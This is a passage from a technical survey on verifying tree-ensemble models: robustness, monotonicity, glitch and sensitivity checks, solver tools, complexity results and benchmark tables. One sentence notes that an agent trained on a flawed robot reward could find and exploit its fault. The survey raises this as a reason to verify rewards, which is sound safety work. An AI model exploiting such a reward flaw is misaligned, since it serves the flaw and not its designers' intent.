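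Checking the large-spread voting forest on all the digit images took 129 seconds and 0.03 gigabytes of memory. Silva took 14,448 seconds and 64 gigabytes on the ordinary forest, and left 190 images undecided. For boosted ensembles, checking 500 clothing images at the largest radius took 4 seconds instead of 3,448. Each tool ran on its own model, so these comparisons measure the combined benefit of changing the tool and the model. The benefit also depends on the data. On the boosted digit models, Silva took only 1 to 4 seconds while the new tool took 3 to 13, a result Calzavara and colleagues could not clearly explain.

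Training takes up some of the time saved in checking. Most of the voting forests took under three minutes to train, but 101 trees of depth 6 on web spam took half an hour at the largest radius.

The guarantee also depends on the radius chosen before training. The modified robot reward, with its gap of 4, meets the condition for a radius of 1.5 but not for one of 2. For a question about the whole input space, the radius has to cover each feature's full range, so no two trees may test the same feature. Calzavara and colleagues left global properties to future work, but they checked three security properties around individual test inputs, such as a limit on how far the score can move when one cheaply changed feature takes any value. Their models for detecting spam on Twitter satisfied all three on every test input and lost at most two points of accuracy. Each check of a full test set took 1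 to 12 seconds.

Tools for unrestricted ensembles have also kept improving. Kumar cites one that combines MILP and SMT solving to analyze the sensitivity of ensembles of 800 trees.

### Fast and hard cases

The table shows how the time for an exact robustness check of one input grows, where $N$ is the number of nodes, $m$ the number of trees, $d$ the number of features, $D$ the depth and $k$ the allowance. The time given for a fixed number of features comes from listing every cell, which is practical only when there are very few features.

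| Model | Largest change in any one feature | Number of changed features | Total or straight-line change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | $N$ | $N$ | $N$ |
| Sum of stumps | $m \log m$ | $m + d \log d$ | NP-complete |
| Large-spread voting forest | $N + m \log m$ | $N + m \log m$ | $N + m \log m$ |
| Large-spread boosted ensemble | $N$ | NP-hard, but $m \cdot k \cdot 2^D$ is small when few features may change | NP-hard, but pseudo-polynomial after rounding |
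| Any ensemble, fixed number of features | polynomial, with a power that grows with $d$ | polynomial, with a power that grows with $d$ | polynomial, with a power that grows with $d$ |
| Any ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

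## Proving that a score never falls when a feature rises (2020–2026)

A robustness check examines the inputs around one known input, but a monotonicity check must cover the whole input space. It has to rule out every pair of inputs that differ in only one feature and in which the input with the higher value gets the lower score. Since 2020, researchers have used solvers to find such pairs, trained models that have none, and shown that monotonicity can sometimes be proved one tree at a time.

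### Two unknown inputs

The solver has to choose both inputs, $x$ and $x'$, so the integer program or logical formula contains the model twice. In an integer program, both copies can share the threshold variables of the unchanged features. The feature that changes needs two sets, $p_i$ for $x$ and $p'_i$ for $x'$. Each variable is 1 if the feature is below the threshold, so the condition that the feature is at least as high in $x'$ becomes $p'_i \le p_i$. Each copy also needs its own leaf variables.

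Take the requirement that the robot's score never falls with distance. The score simplifies to $-4p_d + 2p_v + 3b_2$, so the fall from $x$ to $x'$ is

$$f(x) - f(x') = -4(p_d - p'_d) + 3(b_2 - b'_2).$$

If the distance crosses its threshold, $p_d = 1$ and $p'_d = 0$, which forces $b'_2 = 0$. The fall is then at most $-4 + 3 = -1$, so the score rises by at least 1. If the distance stays on one side of the threshold, the score doesn't change. The largest possible fall is therefore 0, so the requirement holds. For the requirement that the score never rise with speed, the same kind of program returns the known counterexample, $(1, 4)$ and $(1, 6)$.

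Large ensembles are harder to verify because a monotonicity check over the whole input space has to keep every leaf in both copies of the ensemble, whereas a robustness check can ignore the leaves outside its radius.

In theory, however, the problem is in the same complexity class as robustness. The 3-SAT construction from Kantchelian and colleagues can be adapted by adding a test on a new feature $r$ at the top of every tree. If $r$ is below 0.5, the input continues into the old tree, and otherwise the tree gives 0. The score can fall as $r$ rises only if the old sum was above zero somewhere, which happens exactly when the 3-SAT instance has a solution. Deciding whether a monotonicity violation exists is therefore NP-complete, even for trees four tests deep. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports that checking monotonicity is also as hard as certifying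 robustness for neural networks, and that the same solvers apply.

### Testing a model through a stand-in tree

Arnab Sharma and Heike Wehrheim of Paderborn University wrote *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* for cases where the tester can query a model but cannot see inside it. They illustrate the problem with a small tree that grants loans according to income, in thousands of dollars, and the length of the applicant's current contract:

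| Contract | Income | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| below 10 | below 30 | none |
| below 10 | 30 or more | high |
| 10 or more | below 50 | medium |
| 10 or more | 50 or more | high |

The tree predicts the correct loan for all five of its training records, in which longer contracts never come with smaller loans. Yet it gives an applicant with an income of 30 a high loan for a contract of 9 and a medium loan for a contract of 10. Z3 found this pair by solving a formula that contains two copies of the tree.

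To test a black-box model, Sharma and Wehrheim trained a decision tree on the model's outputs and searched the tree for pairs of inputs that violate monotonicity. They then checked each pair on the model itself. If none was a real violation, they added the model's outputs for those pairs to the training data, retrained the tree and searched again. Every violation this method reports is real, but the model may still have violations even if Z3 proves the tree monotone.

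The method found violations in 68 of 90 models, which came from nine training algorithms and ten datasets. Two forms of random testing found violations in 58 and 42 of the models. In nine models, random testing found violations that the method using stand-in trees missed. All nine came from two datasets that the algorithms could not fit well, and the stand-in trees seem to have been poor copies of those models.

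Ten of the 90 models were trained with LightGBM's monotonicity constraints on, which should have made violations impossible. Two of them still had violations, which both random methods missed. Turning on a constraint in a training library therefore doesn't remove the need to check the finished model.

### Repairing a model one pair at a time

Yizheng Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the graph of overlapping leaves, built the check into training. They wanted spam and malware detectors that attackers could not evade cheaply, and defined five global properties. For a detector of Twitter spam accounts, these were:

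- **Monotonicity:** the spam score never falls as an account follows more people or posts a larger share of links, and never rises with its age or number of followers.
- **Stability:** changing one cheap feature, such as the number of tweets, moves the score by at most 8.
- **High confidence:** if the detector is at least 98% sure that an account is spam, changing any one cheap feature cannot clear it.
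- **Redundancy:** an attacker cannot clear such an account by changing cheap features from only one group, such as the two that count tweets.
- **Small neighbourhood:** if every feature changes by at most a tenth of its standard deviation, the score moves by at most 5.

They used market prices to decide which features are cheap to change. On an underground forum, accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for accounts with longer names. An attacker can therefore lengthen a name for free but has to pay for a very short one.

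Training alternates between adding a tree to improve accuracy and using Gurobi to search two copies of the model for a pair of inputs that violates a property. When Gurobi finds a pair, the training program turns it into a constraint on the leaf values, retrains the model under all the constraints so far, and searches again. The process always ends, but it may end without a valid model if the constraints contradict each other.

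The robot's fault, for example, can be repaired with one constraint. State $(1, 4)$ reaches leaves a1 and b1, and state $(1, 6)$ reaches leaves a1 and b2. Let $a_1$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the values of these leaves. The score must not rise from the first state to the second, so $a_1 + b_2 \le a_1 + b_1$, which simplifies to $b_2 \le b_1$. The current values are $b_2 = 2$ and $b_1 = 1$, and the smallest change that satisfies the constraint sets both to 1.5. The score near an obstacle is then −1.5 at any speed. Far away, it is 2.5 at low speed and 0 at high speed. The constraint removes the fault for every pair of states in those two cells, and the score still never falls with distance.

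Chen and colleagues use models that are slightly more general than trees. Each leaf becomes a separate rule with its own conditions, and retraining can change both the conditions and the values. The table compares their detectors with two built with XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees.

| Twitter spam detector | Spam caught | False alarms | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 87.0% | 2.3% | none |
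| XGBoost with monotone constraints | 86.7% | 2.7% | monotonicity |
| Chen and colleagues, monotonicity only | 83.2% | 3.2% | monotonicity |
| Chen and colleagues, all five | 81.6% | 2.4% | all five |

Enforcing all five properties lowered the share of spam caught by 5.4 percentage points and raised false alarms by 0.1 points. For monotonicity alone, XGBoost's built-in constraints produced a better detector than the repair loop. The loop is worth using for the other four properties, which those constraints cannot express.

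The median training time on this dataset was 29 hours, compared with a minute for ordinary XGBoost, even though the detector with all five properties had only six rounds of boosting with trees up to five tests deep.

### Constraints built into training libraries

XGBoost users can impose monotone constraints with one extra setting. In the documentation's example, (1, −1) requires that the score never fall when the first feature rises and never rise when the second feature rises. The library enforces these constraints while it grows each tree.

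Suppose the score must never fall when a particular feature rises. The training program rejects any split on that feature that would give the side with lower feature values the higher output. Later splits on the lower side could still create a leaf whose output exceeds that of a leaf on the upper side, so the program also has to pass limits on leaf outputs down the tree.

Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, describe how LightGBM limited outputs at the time to keep trees monotone. If a split gives outputs of 0.3 and 0.6, the midpoint of 0.45 becomes a ceiling for all outputs on the lower side and a floor for all outputs on the upper side. The resulting tree is always monotone, but the rule forbids many other monotone trees.

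In the example, another split then divides the upper side by a second feature, into parts with outputs of 0.5 and 0.8. Some training points on the lower side have a true value of 0.7 and fall in the same range of the second feature as the 0.8 part. LightGBM's midpoint rule limits their output to 0.45. A looser rule limits it to the lowest output on the upper side, 0.5. The most precise rule compares only parts that overlap in the second feature, so the limit is 0.8 and the tree can output 0.7 for these points.

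On census data, the best combination of these ideas reduced training loss by up to 1% in the early rounds of boosting, compared with LightGBM's own constraints. The gain later shrank to about 0.1%, since further trees can correct much of the error an over-constrained tree leaves.

Such constraints apply only to numerical features, because categories have no natural order. Some libraries also include their own check. H2O's documentation page *monotone_constraints* describes one, off by default, that tests whether each node's prediction lies between those of its two children.

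Language models can build monotone trees too. In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-5 to build single monotone decision trees for four datasets. The trees scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on an index from −1 to 1, where 1 means that sampling found no violations. Prompting does not guarantee monotonicity, but an exact check of a single tree is very fast.

### Monotone trees add up to a monotone score

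A program can check one tree by comparing its leaves in pairs. Two inputs that differ only in feature $j$ can reach two different leaves only if the leaves' boxes overlap in every other feature. A tree's boxes are disjoint, so one box in such a pair must lie entirely below the other in feature $j$. The tree violates monotonicity in $j$ exactly when the lower box in some such pair has the higher value. A tree five tests deep has at most 32 leaves and therefore at most 496 pairs.

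This also settles the question for an ensemble whose trees are all monotone. Let $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $j$, with $x_j \le x'_j$. Then

$$f(x') - f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big( T_m(x') - T_m(x) \big) \ge 0,$$

because no term in the sum is negative. The constant $\beta_0$ cancels out. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which uses constrained boosted trees to predict how well substances dissolve, states the result for weighted sums and requires that no weight be negative, since a negative weight would reverse a tree's direction.

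The argument still holds when the computer rounds its sums. Each partial sum is rounded to the nearest number the computer can represent, and rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. The computed score is therefore also monotone, as long as the program adds the trees' outputs in the same order for every input.

Kumar used this argument on the earthquake model, which should never predict a lower risk of spreading when shaking is stronger. For a version with 100 constrained trees, Z3 took 480 seconds to prove this property using two copies of the whole model. Checking the trees one at a time took 0.6 seconds in total.

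The converse is false, as the robot's reward shows. At high speed, tree 2 falls from 2 to −1 as distance increases, but tree 1 rises by 4 at the same threshold, so the total rises from −1 to 0. Checking each tree separately finds a violation in tree 2, although the total reward has none. A model that fails this check may therefore still have a score that never falls. The sum of each tree's largest fall is a sound upper bound on how far the score can drop, but for the robot this bound is 3 and the true value is 0.

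Ordinary boosted ensembles usually fail the tree-by-tree check, because later trees correct earlier ones by lowering the score where it was too high. A checker can instead merge a few trees at a time and check each group, since a sum of monotone groups is also monotone. Merging the robot's two trees is enough to prove that its reward is monotone. If merging becomes too slow, the checker can still search over two copies of the whole model, which can find faults quickly. For Kumar's unconstrained model, Z3 took less than a second to find a site where raising the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowered the predicted risk.

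Kumar also tested explainable boosting machines, which add up functions of one or two features each. In the unconstrained version, the function for shaking had 272 falling segments, and Kumar counted the model as violating the rule. Those segments alone do not prove a violation, because functions that combine shaking with another feature could compensate for them. However, the model's predictions do show a violation, because the predicted risk fell at some point as shaking increased in 116 of 120 sampled site profiles.

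### The price in accuracy

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measured how much monotone constraints reduce the performance of models that predict loan defaults and bankruptcies. The study used five public datasets and three libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), and tuned constrained and unconstrained models the same way. Its main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

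The constraints lowered AUC by at most 2.9%, and in one case raised it slightly. On the largest dataset, which had over 800,000 loans for training, AUC fell by 0.1% on average. The constraints hurt performance most on a set of Polish company accounts, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 features. AUC fell by 2.4% on average there, but the squared error of the predicted probabilities rose by 12.9%, so a model can keep most of its ability to rank cases while its probabilities get noticeably worse.

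Kumar's constraints reduced performance far more, with accuracy falling from 82.5% to 69.3% when three of the four features had to be monotone. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that to be the main reason. Koklev finds that constraints reduce performance little where the data already follow them, and Kumar's accurate models had evidently fitted patterns that break the rules. Some of those patterns may be specific to the one city and one earthquake in the data, in which case part of the lost accuracy would not have carried over to another site. Kumar did not test the models elsewhere.

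### Rules about levels and combinations

A monotone constraint fixes the direction in which a feature moves the score but not the score's level, which Kumar's other three rules limit. One covers sites over 2.5 km from an open edge with weak shaking, and another applies the same rule only to flat ground. Under the third, the model should never predict spreading where the groundwater is deeper than 5 m. A model whose risk falls steadily with groundwater depth can still predict spreading at 5.01 m if the other features raise the score enough. The table shows which rules Kumar proved for each model.

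| Model | Accuracy | Stronger shaking never lowers risk | Deep groundwater | Far and weak shaking | Far, weak and flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 82.5% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| XGBoost, three monotone features | 69.3% | proved | violated | violated | violated |
| Explainable boosting | 80.1% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| Explainable boosting, monotone in shaking | 70.5% | proved | violated | violated | violated |
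| Explainable boosting, four monotone features | 67.2% | proved | violated | proved | proved |

The last model fails the groundwater rule by very little, with a predicted probability of 50.3% at a depth of 5.003 m.

Kumar's wider comparison covered 33 variants, none of which combined an accuracy above 80% with full compliance. A variant counted as fully compliant if its predicted risk never fell as shaking increased in any of 120 sampled profiles. Sampling is enough to support the negative result, because each violation it finds is real, but it does not prove that the compliant variants obey the rule everywhere. Kumar ran the solver only on representative models.

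About 58% of the sites did not spread, so a model that always answers "no spreading" has that accuracy and satisfies all four rules. The most compliant model is about nine percentage points more accurate than this baseline.

Monotonicity makes rules about levels easier to check. If a score is monotone in every feature, its maximum over any box lies at one corner, so running the model once there shows whether the score can exceed a limit. The robot's repaired reward rises with distance and never rises with speed, so its highest score for distances from 1 to 3 and speeds from 4 to 6 is 2.5, at $(3, 4)$.

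Designers can also enforce such a rule after training. Kumar suggests clamping the output, which here would mean setting any positive score to zero wherever a rule forbids spreading. If the model's score already moves in the right direction as each feature changes, clamping preserves this, because it lowers scores only where risk should be lowest.

Testing would probably have missed the fault in the rule on distance and shaking. Kumar evaluated the unconstrained XGBoost model on a grid of 1.6 billion points, with 200 values for each feature, and found no violation in a three-minute search. Z3 found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations occur only at distances from 2.500 to 2.505 km on nearly flat ground, a narrow region between two grid lines. Random sampling would have worked better than a grid, since up to about one point in 1.7 million would land in that region, but a tester would not know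 how many points to draw.

Explanations of single predictions can't replace verification either. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, divides a prediction among the features. At one site with groundwater at 5.65 m, the model gave a 91% chance of spreading. SHAP ranked groundwater depth as the least important of the four features, although the depth made the prediction a violation.

### Glitches

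For many features, nobody knows which direction is right, or the right direction changes along the way. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for a narrower fault that is suspicious in either case. A glitch is a place where a small, steady increase in one feature makes the output jump one way and then back. Formally, it consists of three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ that differ only in feature $i$, with $x_i^- < x_i < x_i^+$, such that $f(x)$ is lower than both other outputs or higher than both. Its magnitude is

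$$\frac{\min\big(|f(x) - f(x^-)|,\ |f(x) - f(x^+)|\big)}{x_i^+ - x_i^-}.$$

One of their examples comes from a model that predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant. One feature measures dents in the outlines of cells, and more dents usually mean a higher risk. As this feature rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, with everything else fixed, the predicted probability falls from 80% to 29% and then rises to 71%. Dividing the smaller of these two changes, 0.42, by the feature's total change, 0.0032, gives a magnitude of about 130. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this behaviour was wrong.

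A monotone model has no glitches, because its output never reverses direction as a feature rises, but neither do some models that are far from monotone. A tree ensemble's output changes only at thresholds, so a glitch needs at least two thresholds on the same feature. The robot's original reward has only one threshold per feature, so it has no glitches, even though it wrongly rises with speed near an obstacle.

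Glitches are also rarer than robustness violations. Chandra and colleagues searched near 2,200 test inputs of one classifier and found 258 places where a small change flipped the decision, and 34 glitches. In 35 of the 258 places, the training data contained different labels close by, so a flip was to be expected.

Finding glitches is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. The proof again starts from 3-SAT, but uses two trees for each clause and one extra feature that acts as a switch. The first tree of each pair checks its clause when the switch is low, the second checks it when the switch is high, and all the trees give 0 in between. With $m$ clauses, the score can go from $m$ to 0 and back to $m$ only if some assignment makes every clause true.

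The group's tool, Vikriti, puts three copies of the model into an integer program. It requires the decision to flip and flip back, so it misses oscillations that stay on one side of the cut-off. A reward has no cut-off, so a search for glitches in a reward model would have to drop this condition.

Vikriti found glitches in all 15 models that Chandra and colleagues tested. They say it handles up to 1,000 trees, a depth of 8 and hundreds of features within about an hour and a half, but no single model combined those sizes, and the 5,000-second limit applied to each run. The table shows searches for a glitch in one chosen feature, and its average times exclude unfinished runs.

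| Trees | Depth | Average time per feature | Unfinished features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (ijcnn, robust training) | 8 | 29 s | 0 |
| 302 (machine failure) | 8 | 805 s | 0 |
| 700 (heart failure) | 5 | 626 s | 0 |
| 1,000 (two classes, ordinary training) | 4 | 216 s | 2 |
| 1,000 (two classes, robust training) | 5 | 2,195 s | 21 |

Searching for the largest glitch in any feature was harder. The search timed out on five of the 15 models, including one with only 60 trees of depth 3, though Gurobi still returned the largest glitch it had found. Z3 was much slower than Gurobi. It produced answers for only five models, and on one with 20 trees it averaged 1,149 seconds per feature, compared with 0.8 seconds for Gurobi.

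In 2021, Yizheng Chen and colleagues used their solver to prove some XGBoost models monotone and to refute others. The two-input search that Devos and colleagues published in 2020 can also express the question. Chandra and colleagues cite Chen's paper, but in 2025 they wrongly stated that no known tool automatically checks the monotonicity of tree ensembles. They gave this as one reason for focusing on glitches, and they estimated monotonicity violations by random sampling. Chen's XGBoost models had at most ten trees, and Kumar's later proof covered 100 trees over four features. None of these papers demonstrates a complete check for unconstrained ensembles of many hundreds of trees. Vikriti could probably be adapted to attempt one with a small change, since monotonicity needs two copies of the model instead of three.

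## Which features can change a decision, and over how much of the input space (2021–2026)

A monotone constraint fixes the direction in which a feature may move a score. For some features, any movement is a fault. A lender's model should not treat two applicants differently if they differ only in sex, and a model that scores written answers should not prefer one merely because it is longer. Sensitivity checks cover requirements of this kind. In symbols, a model is sensitive to a set of features $F$ if there are two inputs $x$ and $x'$ with

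$$x_i = x'_i \ \text{ for all } i \notin F, \qquad f(x) > 0 \ge f(x').$$

If a solver proves that no such pair exists, the features in $F$ never change a decision.

Sensitivity considers changes only to the named features, but unlike local robustness, it allows changes of any size from any starting point. It also ignores direction, unlike monotonicity. The robot's score never falls as distance increases, as it should, but the decision is still sensitive to distance because at low speed, more distance raises the score from −2 to 2, which changes the decision. Sensitivity requires only two different decisions, whereas Yizheng Chen's stability property limits how far the score moves, and a glitch requires the output to turn back.

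The table shows what happens to the robot when only its speed changes and the operator accepts scores above 0.

| Cell | Score | Score at the other speed | Decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| near, slow | −2 | −1 | no |
| near, fast | −1 | −2 | no |
| far, slow | 2 | 0 | yes |
| far, fast | 0 | 2 | yes |

Speed can change the decision in two of the four cells. This count misses the known fault near obstacles because both scores there are below zero. A reward has no cut-off, so its designer would do better to count the cells where speed changes the score by more than a chosen margin. The score changes by more than 0.5 in all four cells, but by more than 1.5 only in the two far ones.

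The simplest way to make a feature irrelevant is to leave it out of training, since no tree can then test it. Verification is useful when the model needs the feature for another purpose, or when another feature can act as a proxy for it, as a postcode can for race. Devos and colleagues allowed for such proxies in 2021, when they listed fairness among the things a tree verifier should check.

### One changing feature is enough to make the problem hard

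Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* that some changes of decision matter more than others. In their example, the score from a model that recommends television programmes moves from −1.1 to 0.7 when one feature changes, and from 10.1 to −9.9 when another does. They therefore add a margin $p$, counting a change only if the model gives one input a probability of at least $0.5 + p$ and the other at most $0.5 - p$. With $p = 0.15$, one score must be at least 0.62 and the other at most −0.62. At that margin the robot's reward is still sensitive to distance, but no longer to speed, because a score of 0 means a probability of exactly 50%.

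They proved that the problem is NP-complete even when only one feature may change and no tree is more than three tests deep. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to trees with a single test. The proof starts from the subset-sum problem with a target $k$. Each whole number in the set gets its own feature and a tree that outputs either that number or 0. One more tree tests a switch feature and outputs $-k - 0.5$ or $-k + 0.5$. Flipping the switch moves the total from below zero to above zero only if the chosen numbers add up to exactly $k$.

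The cut-off makes this case hard. Features do not interact in a sum of single-test trees, so a program can immediately find the largest possible change in the score. The difficulty is in finding a starting score close enough to zero for that change to alter the decision. A designer who only wants to know how far one feature can move a reward of this form does not need to find such a starting score.

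### Whole-number constraints

Ahmad and colleagues wrote the search as pseudo-Boolean constraints, in which every variable is 0 or 1 and each constraint compares a weighted sum of variables with a limit. As in a monotonicity check, the problem contains two copies of the model. The leaf values are decimals, so their tool, SensPB, multiplies them by a precision factor $\alpha$ and rounds them to whole numbers. It rounds up for the input that must score high and down for the input that must score low.

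This rounding can only make a pair easier to find, so the answer "no pair exists" is a proof. A reported pair may miss the required margin, but by at most $(m+1)/\alpha$ in each score, where $m$ is the number of trees. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was ten times the number of trees, which limits the error to about 0.1. The required scores were 0.62 and −0.62, so every reported pair still changes the decision.

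The table gives the average time to check one feature. The last column is for an ordinary SMT encoding with a one-hour limit.

| Model | Trees | Depth | SensPB | SMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, ordinary training | 20 | 5 | 5.8 s | 57 s |
| Cod-rna | 80 | 4 | 8.3 s | 106 s |
| MNIST, two classes | 50 | 6 | 15 s | timed out |
| Synthetic data | 200 | 6 | 16 s | timed out |
| ijcnn, robust training | 60 | 8 | 331 s | timed out |
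| Higgs | 100 | 8 | 1,188 s | timed out |

Some SensPB runs on the last two models also reached the limit. Ahmad and colleagues adapted Veritas to look for the largest difference between two inputs, but it found no pair within an hour on the Higgs and MNIST models.

On Cod-rna, each of the eight features could by itself turn a fairly confident "yes" into a fairly confident "no". Training for robustness reduced the share of such features from 36% to 18% on a breast-cancer dataset and from 80% to 44% on the diabetes data.

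### Cancelling the leaves that cannot change

Varshney and colleagues built their tool, SViM, on the integer program from Kantchelian and colleagues, which in its original form was slower than SensPB on this problem. Many leaves have no test on a changing feature anywhere on their path. If one of the two inputs reaches such a leaf, so does the other, and the leaf's value cancels out of the difference between their scores. SViM adds this as a constraint and requires the remaining leaves to account for the whole difference. It also has the solver maximise that difference, which guides the search towards a valid pair. The extra constraints leave the set of solutions unchanged, so the answers stay exact.

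Tree 1 tests only distance, so it cancels out when only the robot's speed changes. Going from slow to fast changes the output of tree 2 by +1 near an obstacle and by −2 elsewhere.

The group asked 1,290 questions about single features of two-class models, allowing one hour on one processor core for each question. SViM answered all of them, while the older integer program timed out on 153 and SensPB on 205. On models with more than two classes, which SensPB cannot handle, SViM answered all 538 questions, while the older program timed out on 256. Letting up to five features change together made the search faster, since fewer features then have to stay the same.

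No model in the paper had 800 trees of depth 8, although the summary mentions that combination. The 800-tree models had a maximum depth of 5 or 6, and the two-class models of depth 8 had 60 trees.

### Counterexamples that no one will ever meet

A search over the whole input space can return very strange inputs. One of Varshney and colleagues' models predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. To show that sex can change the prediction, the plain search returned an 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week without pay and has both large capital gains and large capital losses. On handwritten digits, it returned two shapeless blobs, one classified as a 3 and the other as an 8. A developer can fairly object that the model will never receive such inputs, and the same is true of any global check, including the monotonicity checks.

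One of SViM's two ways to find more realistic pairs is to rank them by likelihood. It computes the share of training records that fall in each interval of each feature, then multiplies these shares to get a likelihood for the whole input. The solver looks for the pair with the highest product. This treats the features as independent, so the likelihood can be wrong. For example, if 20% of a robot's logged states are near an obstacle and 30% are fast, but none are both, the product still gives the near, fast cell a likelihood of 6%.

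SViM can also exclude regions that contain no training records. An SMT solver finds these regions as boxes, each defined by limits on up to three features, and the search must stay outside them. In the robot example, this removes the near, fast cell.

Varshney and colleagues measured how far the counterexamples lay from the nearest training record, ignoring the features that were free to change. The average distance was 0.57 for the plain search, 0.31 with empty boxes excluded, 0.26 with the likelihood ranking, and 0.17 with both. In about 86% of cases, the search with both found a counterexample closer to the training data than the plain search did.

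The likelihood only ranks the available pairs, so if there are none, the feature provably never changes a decision. But if boxes are excluded, the proof doesn't cover the inputs inside them.

A pair of inputs can be close to the data and still be impossible. For sex, the combined method returned a pair describing a 46-year-old with a doctorate who works 50 hours a week, which is close to a real record. Both inputs also list the person as a "husband", because only sex is allowed to change, so one of them describes a woman who is a husband. Any search that changes sex alone can produce such a pair. A designer can instead let both features change and add a constraint that links them.

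Leaving out unfamiliar inputs can hide faults that matter in a reward model. A search that avoids regions missing from careful drivers' logs could miss the fault in the robot's reward, and an agent trained on that reward could then find it. Kumar makes a similar point about earthquake models, whose physically wrong predictions lay where data were sparse, and considers reliable predictions most important there. It makes sense to run the unrestricted check first, then use the realistic search to decide which failures to fix soonest.

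### Counting sensitive cells

One counterexample shows that a feature can matter, but the fault might affect a single cell or most of the input space. Naik and colleagues presented a tool called XCount at the 2026 conference on Computer-Aided Verification. It counts the cells from which changing only the chosen features can move the score by more than a margin $G$. The change may cross at most $d$ of those features' thresholds. In their nine-cell example, with $G = 80$ and $d = 1$, two cells qualify because crossing one threshold switches the score between −15 and 70, a difference of 85.

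XCount stores trees as decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no tests that keep only one copy of any repeated part. Counting is easy once a diagram exists, but a single diagram for the whole ensemble soon takes up too much memory. XCount therefore compares two intervals of the chosen feature at a time. It makes two versions of each tree by fixing the feature to each interval and removing the tests this settles, then subtracts one version from the other. Adding up these differences across the trees gives a smaller diagram that involves only the other features.

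The robot's speed has one pair of intervals, slow and fast. They differ by 1 near an obstacle and by 2 elsewhere. With $G = 1.5$, only the part away from the obstacle qualifies, and it represents two cells, one at each speed.

If speed had three intervals, a medium-speed cell could qualify through a change to slow and again through a change to fast. Adding the counts for the two pairs would then include it twice. XCount avoids this with a random sample of qualifying cells:

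1. Before adding cells from a new pair of intervals, it deletes any cells in the sample that also qualify through that pair.
2. It then draws a fresh sample from all the cells that qualify through the new pair.
3. If the sample becomes too large, it discards each cell with probability one half and halves the sampling rate.

The estimate is the final sample size divided by the sampling rate. For example, 5,000 cells at a rate of 1 in 1,024 give an estimate of about 5.1 million. If the sample limit is about 6,600 cells, the estimate is within 10% of the true count with at least 90% probability. If a regulator allows sensitivity in at most 1% of cells, then at that confidence an estimate below 0.9% is enough to pass the model, and one above 1.1% is enough to reject it.

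Naik and colleagues compared four methods on 3,194 counting problems, with 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory for each. Ganak and ApproxMC are general tools that count the solutions to a logical formula.

| Method | Type of count | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| XCount | approximate, with stated error and confidence | 1,552 |
| Ganak | exact | 721 |
| ApproxMC | approximate, with stated error and confidence | 579 |
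| One diagram for the whole ensemble | exact | 153 |

XCount solved 2.15 times as many problems as Ganak, but fewer than half of the total and fewer than half of those involving models with more than 400 thresholds. Where an exact count was available, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it. These runs allowed a change to cross only one threshold, so they don't measure effects that build up over several thresholds.

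XCount keeps most of its advantage without sampling. In a separate test on 509 problems from census data, the sampling version solved 345, a version that exactly merged the counts solved 289, and the single diagram solved 68.

Naik and colleagues also used the counts to study regularisation, which penalises complex models during training. They trained models on the census data with four strengths of a penalty on the size of leaf values and counted sensitive cells for 13 features. To make the counts comparable, they split the input space into cells using the thresholds of all four models. Stronger penalties generally led to fewer sensitive cells and hardly changed accuracy, which was 85.9% at every strength for models with 40 trees of depth 4. Part of the drop in sensitive cells may have occurred because the penalty shrank the leaf values, and therefore the scores, while the margin stayed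 at 0.5.

### Measuring the share of the input space

Counting cells gives a small cell the same weight as a large one. If the robot's distance and speed both run from 0 to 10, the two cells where speed changes the decision are half of the cells but fill 80% of the space. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* measures this share of the space instead. Its tool, BoxQTE, uses an SMT solver to find pairs of boxes with different decisions where changing a protected attribute can move an input from one box to the other. It then calculates how much of the space these pairs affect.

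BoxQTE gives an exact answer if the run finishes and guaranteed bounds if it stops early. For example, if it has checked 90% of the space and found that the attribute can change the decision in 5% of the whole space, the true share is between 5% and 15%. Checking the largest boxes first narrows the bounds sooner. In one run, the bounds were 1.4 percentage points apart after 250 seconds, compared with 60.5 points without this ordering.

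On a bank's marketing data, age could change the model's decision in 8.2% of the input space. On German credit data, gender could change it in 2.2% of the space and age in 0.04%. Four existing test generators found between 12 and 1,930 cases of the age effect in an hour. BoxQTE measured the whole affected region in 27 seconds and drew almost a million examples from it in another five seconds. On the census data, it proved in under a tenth of a second that neither race nor gender could change the decision, probably because the trees did not test them.

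These percentages give equal weight to every combination of feature values, however unlikely, so the share of customers affected could be much higher or lower than the 8.2% for age.

BoxQTE can also compare people who differ slightly in other respects, for example by up to 10% of each numerical feature's range. Some violations are then unavoidable, because any decision that depends on income must separate some people with nearly equal incomes. BoxQTE can reduce this problem by counting only inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a chosen level.

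BoxQTE finished all 25 of its main test problems within ten minutes, taking 131 seconds on average. Three versions of a method adapted from neural networks each finished between five and nine of them. But all the models had 50 trees of depth 3, and the number of box pairs to check grows steeply with model size. SViM can search for one sensitive pair in models with 16 times as many trees.

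## Reward functions learned as trees, and what can be proved of them (2021–2025)

The checks described so far work on any tree model, whatever its output represents. Bewley and Lecue limited their reward function to a single small tree so that people could read it. The small size also makes verification easier, because a program can compare every pair of leaves in a 20-leaf tree in a fraction of a second.

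### From comparisons to leaf values

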